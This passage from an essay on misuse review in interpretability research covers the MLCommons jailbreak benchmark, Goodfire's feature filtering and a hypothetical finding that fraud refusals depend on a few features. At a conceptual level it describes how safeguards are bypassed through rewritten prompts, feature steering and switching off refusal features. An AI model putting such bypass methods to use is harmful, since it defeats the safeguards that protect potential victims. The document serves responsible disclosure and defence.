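These figures don't measure how often interpretability researchers withhold material. A hacking agent is a working program that someone can point at a new target, whereas many interpretability papers offer only an explanation. An explanation of why a safeguard fails may also help defenders directly, so the same method of counting could underestimate how much interpretability papers help them. Happe and Cito examined only what researchers reported, not private warnings or whether anyone misused the released code, so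 their review does not show that withholding prevented harm.

Keeping a tool private may slow attackers, but it does not repair the model or help its owner test it, so interpretability researchers have reason not to treat withholding as a complete response to misuse. Researchers who withhold something should say what it is and why, so that readers can distinguish a safety decision from missing data. They should also give defenders something useful, such as a measurement that shows whether their own model has the weakness.

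## Reviewing possible misuse before release

Before researchers decide what to withhold, they need a misuse review to assess who could abuse a finding, how, and how much its release would help them. The review examines the paper, code or trained tool that the researchers are about to release, whereas red-teaming attacks a model to see where its safeguards fail. A model may fail a red-team test because of a trick so well known that publishing the result gives attackers nothing new, while a report on a model that resisted every attack may still describe a method that works on other models.

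### The steps of a review

1. *Name the plausible abusers.* "Malicious actors" is too vague. A fraudster, a hobbyist who strips safeguards from models and a state laboratory want different things, and a release may help only one of them.
2. *Work out what access and skill each abuser needs.* Reviewers should do this separately for each item in the release. A fraudster who can do nothing with a list of components may be able to paste in a prompt.
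3. *Estimate the uplift over public methods.* This means trying the best public method on the same model and comparing the results. If reviewers compare the finding with no attack at all, almost everything looks dangerous.
4. *Describe the worst realistic harm.* This is the worst outcome that one of the named abusers could plausibly bring about with the release, which is usually much less than the worst anyone can imagine.
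5. *List possible mitigations.* The team might remove an item, wait for the developer to act or give access only to approved researchers.
6. *Settle who can stop or change the release.* A reviewer without this power can only advise, so the team should agree on it before the review begins.

If the team removes something, reviewers should re-estimate the uplift from what remains, because a reader may be able to rebuild the missing part from public material. They should also record what defenders would lose, because a review that counts only possible misuse will nearly always favour withholding. Lent and colleagues advise researchers to consider the harm of not doing a study as well as the harm of doing it, and the same applies to publication.

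### How MLCommons reviewed its benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gives a fairly full account of a review of possible misuse before release. The benchmark measures how often eight open-weight models give unsafe answers to plain requests and to the same requests rewritten to get past safeguards. Across the models, the rate rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent for rewritten ones. MLCommons had to decide how finely to break down these figures, because a table showing which model fails on which subject would also help an attacker choose a model.

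MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible, because nobody can take back published results. It judged the material by its worst realistic harm rather than the harm expected in a typical case. For each subject, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful purpose, and how sophisticated the likely abusers were. It also considered whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical resources. It does not explain how it weighed these factors, so an outsider could not repeat the decision.

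The review led to different plans for the two most sensitive subjects. For indiscriminate weapons, where the need for specialised knowledge is a major obstacle to causing catastrophic harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because the content has no lawful purpose. But child-safety experts said that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

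At the suggestion of a member organisation, MLCommons also agreed to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error. The first version could not meet this condition because the automated judge made more mistakes than MLCommons had aimed for and gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and each subject had only 24 original prompts. MLCommons therefore published an overall grade for each model but withheld each model's results by subject. It kept the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

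Several parts of this approach suit interpretability research. A published mechanism is as hard to withdraw as a benchmark score. The accuracy condition may matter even more here, because a mistaken claim that a company's safeguard depends on one circuit could damage the company even if nobody attacks the model. Researchers will find it harder to put a margin of error on an explanation than on a percentage, but they can at least report how much of the behaviour their circuit accounts for.

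Other parts of MLCommons's approach are specific to benchmarks. It withheld its prompts partly because developers could train their models on them and get better scores without becoming safer. This reason doesn't apply to a paper about one weakness, which produces no benchmark score. A paper about one model also can't obscure that model's results by averaging them with those of other models. The benchmark covers only attacks through prompts, not attacks that alter a model's weights or need access to its internal states, so MLCommons did not have to judge what someone could do with a downloaded model and the name of a component.

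### Reviews of interpretability tools

The interpretability company Goodfire used sparse autoencoders in its early products to break a model's activations into readable features. Users could see which features were active and strengthen or weaken them to change the model's behaviour. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which accompanied the first release in September 2024, the company had removed a large share of the harmful features beforehand and also filtered users' requests and the model's answers.

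Removing a feature changes the tool but not the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so that

x = x̂ + ε

where x is the model's activations, x̂ is the part the tool reconstructs from its features, and ε is everything it misses. When a user changes a feature, the tool alters x̂, adds ε back unchanged and lets the model continue. If Goodfire deletes a feature, that feature's contribution moves from x̂ into ε. The model still uses the concept, but the user no longer has a control for it. Someone with enough computing power could train a new tool without the deletions, since Goodfire had described its method and named the chat dataset it used.

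Some of Goodfire's observations also suggest that such a filter can miss harmful features. The tools often contained several features that responded to similar inputs. Strengthening one of these was normally enough to encourage a behaviour, but preventing it often meant suppressing several. If a filter missed one of them, a user might therefore still be able to switch the behaviour on. Goodfire also found that the AI model it used to label the features struggled with many of the most influential ones. The company did not explain how it decided which features were harmful, but a filter that relied on those labels could have missed some harmful features.

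Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, from December 2024, reports that the company removed about 30 per cent of the features from its tool for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 3.5 per cent from its tool for a larger one. Both figures include "dead" features, which the tool does not use, so they overstate the number of harmful features. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime from the chat data used in training.

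Goodfire also believed that releasing such tools for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models were not capable enough. The argument is reasonable, but Goodfire published no test to support it, and it weakens as models improve. The company promised to keep tracking these risks and to develop safety evaluations.

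Goodfire's precautions protected its hosted service, Ember, better than its downloadable tools. Before launching Ember, Goodfire filtered features, requests and answers, and it assessed requests from safety researchers for the removed features. In January 2025 it released the tools for download in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Goodfire says on the larger tool's page that it removed toxic features before release. But the filters on requests and answers ran on Goodfire's servers, so they could not protect downloaded copies.

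Goodfire and the testing company Haize Labs used Goodfire's tool to show that changing a model's features could help testers get past its safeguards. This was a test of the model, not an outside review of how the tool might be misused, and Goodfire does not say that Haize Labs assessed whether releasing the tool was safe. The result gave a misuse reviewer something to investigate, since a tool that helps testers in this way could also help attackers.

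In 2024 Goodfire said it would involve red-teaming and safety evaluation organisations in future releases. Its later announcements do not name an outside reviewer or report results from one. One of them, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (April 2025), introduced two downloadable tools for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. It does not mention feature filtering or a misuse review, though Goodfire may have done both without saying so. Goodfire did note that most independent researchers would find R1 difficult to run, which would also limit how many people could misuse the tools.

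### What conferences ask for

Conferences can require some form of misuse review from researchers who would not otherwise do one. Cranor and colleagues report that the USENIX Security conference required every paper submitted for 2025 to include an ethics section. Authors had to consider harm that publishing the work might cause, as well as harm during the research. USENIX could reject a paper that failed to do this, whatever its scientific quality.

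Cranor and colleagues say a conference can have its ordinary reviewers, its senior reviewers or a separate ethics committee check what authors write. They recommend the committee, which examines papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged and can include specialists in fields such as security and philosophy. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for language-processing conferences, have tried this. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on ordinary reviewers to flag papers, and a reviewer who knows interpretability but not security may not notice that a table of components is nearly an exploit.

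University ethics boards are a poor substitute. They exist mainly to protect research participants, and an experiment on a downloaded model may have none. USENIX told authors that boards are not expected to understand security research, and that a board's approval would not settle the conference's concerns.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) proposes a checklist on misuse. Researchers using it report whether they have stated the intended use of what they release, and whether anyone could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. They also report whether they used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them in the subject, and whether its ethics board reviewed and approved the release.

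Kaffee and colleagues based the checklist on a 2022 survey of language researchers. Of the 48 people who completed it, 77 per cent considered misuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third did nothing to prevent it. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated their tasks 3.0 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse, compared with 4.3 for applications of language technology. The harms associated with interpretability were manipulation and "ethics washing", which means making a system look more ethical than it is. Attacks on safeguards were not among them, but the survey was small and took place two years before researchers announced the refusal direction. People interested in misuse were also probably more likely to answer.

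### Do the questions help, and do they come in time?

Lent and colleagues object that in security research the answer to this checklist's questions about harmful uses will typically be "yes". Almost any way past a safeguard could help somebody manipulate or harm people. If the answer is the same for dangerous and harmless papers, reviewers cannot use it to decide which ones need attention.

The objection is right about the wording, since "can" covers only whether misuse is possible. A better question would be what a particular abuser could do after the release that they could not do before, and what evidence supports the answer. Kaffee and colleagues could fairly reply that they intended the checklist only as a starting point for researchers new to the subject. Many researchers seem to need one. In Lent and colleagues' sample of 80 security papers, only 37 per cent mentioned misuse. Some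 researchers claimed that nobody could misuse the defences they proposed, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

Lent and colleagues complain that most researchers treat misuse as an afterthought. By the time a paper reaches a conference, the experiments are finished and the authors may already have posted a preprint. Rejecting the paper then does little to limit the harm. Cranor and colleagues concede that preprint archives lack the oversight of a conference and call the archives' role in responsible research a "work in progress".

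Some precautions are possible only at the start. In one study that Lent and colleagues praise, researchers planted invented records in a model's training data to test whether an attack could recover private data without exposing anyone. An interpretability team could similarly study a safeguard on a harmless subject, or decide before training a powerful tool who would be allowed to have it. Kaffee and colleagues describe an Ethics and Society Review that examines research proposals before the work begins, and a trial found that it influenced the proposals.

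However, a review at the start of a project cannot assess findings that nobody expected. The researchers who discovered the refusal direction had set out to find a circuit, and the glitch tokens turned up during work on a different problem. Kaffee and colleagues also note that possible harms often become clearer once researchers have something to release. A team should therefore review its plans briefly at the start and its actual results before posting a preprint, because waiting for the conference to ask about misuse is too late.

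### Who should do the review

Authors understand their finding best, but they also want to publish it. A student with one strong result has an obvious incentive to conclude that it would give little help to people who want to misuse models. Honest authors can also underestimate the risk. The supervisor of the refusal-direction project later admitted underestimating the demand for an easier way to remove refusals. Someone familiar with hobbyists who modify models might have anticipated that demand.

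A company assessing its own tool benefits from releasing it, as Goodfire did, but a company assessing a paper about a weakness in its model benefits from delay. Consortia can also have conflicts of interest. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA all develop AI models, and their employees worked on the MLCommons benchmark. The condition about margins of error is sensible, but it also spared some developers an unwelcome comparison. MLCommons could have removed any doubt by naming the member organisation that proposed the condition.

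Cranor and colleagues report that conferences already have different rules on financial conflicts of interest. A conference may ban certain papers, require authors to disclose their interests, or let authors decide whether to disclose them. These rules are meant to catch biased evaluations of products, but conferences could easily extend them to reviews of possible misuse. Authors would state who carried out the misuse review, who employed the reviewers, and whether the reviewers could have stopped the release. If the conference uses anonymous peer review, it may have to collect this information separately, because naming an employer can reveal who the authors are.

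Outside reviewers have less to gain from either decision, but their review takes time. Cranor and colleagues warn that flagging a paper for ethics review can delay the decision on it, and that people could abuse this. A competitor might raise a weak objection just to hold up a rival's work. A conference can limit the delay by setting a deadline for the ethics committee and accepting the paper conditionally in the meantime.

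Each outside reviewer is also another person who knows about an unfixed weakness. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that runs many conferences, forbids reviewers from uploading submissions to AI systems that do not promise confidentiality. For a misuse review, the team can reveal the material in stages. A reviewer can often estimate the uplift from a description and a table of success rates, and may need to see the prompts or code only if those figures look doubtful. But secrecy makes it harder to judge the reviewers. Cranor and colleagues suggest that conferences publish the number of ethics reviews and their broad outcomes, while keeping the details confidential.

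Outside review of every interpretability paper would waste a lot of time, since most would help attackers very little. For an ordinary paper, an hour spent going through the steps with a colleague who did not work on the project is probably enough. Cranor and colleagues recommend something similar for researchers who have no formal ethics process. If the worst realistic harm is severe, the team should have an outside specialist in that harm review the paper, and agree in advance to postpone the release if the specialist objects.

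### One finding, reviewed twice

Suppose a team discovers that a model's refusals to help with fraud depend on a small group of features. The team has a description of the mechanism, a list of the features, requests that get past the safeguard, and a script that switches the features off. The table shows how a review of this finding might go for a hosted model, whose developer gave the team access to its internals, and for an open-weight model.

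| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible abusers | Fraudsters with ordinary accounts | Hobbyists who alter models, and fraudsters who download the altered copies |
| Access and skill | Anyone can paste in the requests; the list and script are useless without access to the internals | Anyone can download the weights; the script needs little skill, and using an altered copy needs even less |
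| Uplift | Public tricks get help in 10 of 100 attempts, the new requests in 70 | A public program gets help in 90 of 100 attempts, the new script in 93 |
| Worst realistic harm | Many more convincing scams until the developer adds a filter | Similar scams with no end date, though most could happen without the paper |
| Mitigations | Withhold the requests, add a filter, watch for abuse | Withhold the script and any altered copies, strengthen the next version |
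| Who can stop or change the release | The team, and the developer if the access agreement allows it | The team alone, until it uploads the files |

For the hosted model, the uplift is large but the developer can reduce it. The team should report the weakness privately, wait for a filter and then run the comparison again. If the new requests then succeed in only 12 of 100 attempts, the team has little reason to keep the mechanism or the features secret. It may still have reason to withhold the requests themselves if they work on other companies' models. The gap of 60 attempts may also exaggerate the danger, because a fraudster could already use an open-weight model without safeguards. The reviewers should check whether the hosted model writes noticeably better scams than an open-weight model does.

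With the open-weight model, waiting for a repair would protect almost nobody, since the public program already works nearly as well as the new script. The team can give the developer a few weeks to test its next version and then publish the mechanism and the features. The script, however, could give attackers a larger advantage against a strengthened model. If the public program succeeded in only 10 of 100 attempts on the developer's next version while the script still succeeded in 93, the uplift would be 83 attempts instead of the current three. The reviewers should therefore test the script on strengthened models as well as current ones, and the team should withhold it if it still succeeds against the strengthened ones.

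The decision changes again if the safeguard protects against biological weapons instead of fraud. Success rates are not enough here, because a model can comply with a request and still give useless instructions. A specialist has to judge whether the answers would help, and whether a lack of information is what holds likely abusers back. If they would help, the team studying the hosted model can give the answers to the developer and postpone publication until a filter works. The team studying the open-weight model has no such fix to wait for. If its method would give substantial new help, the team should withhold the method as well as the script, and tell the developer before the developer releases any more weights.
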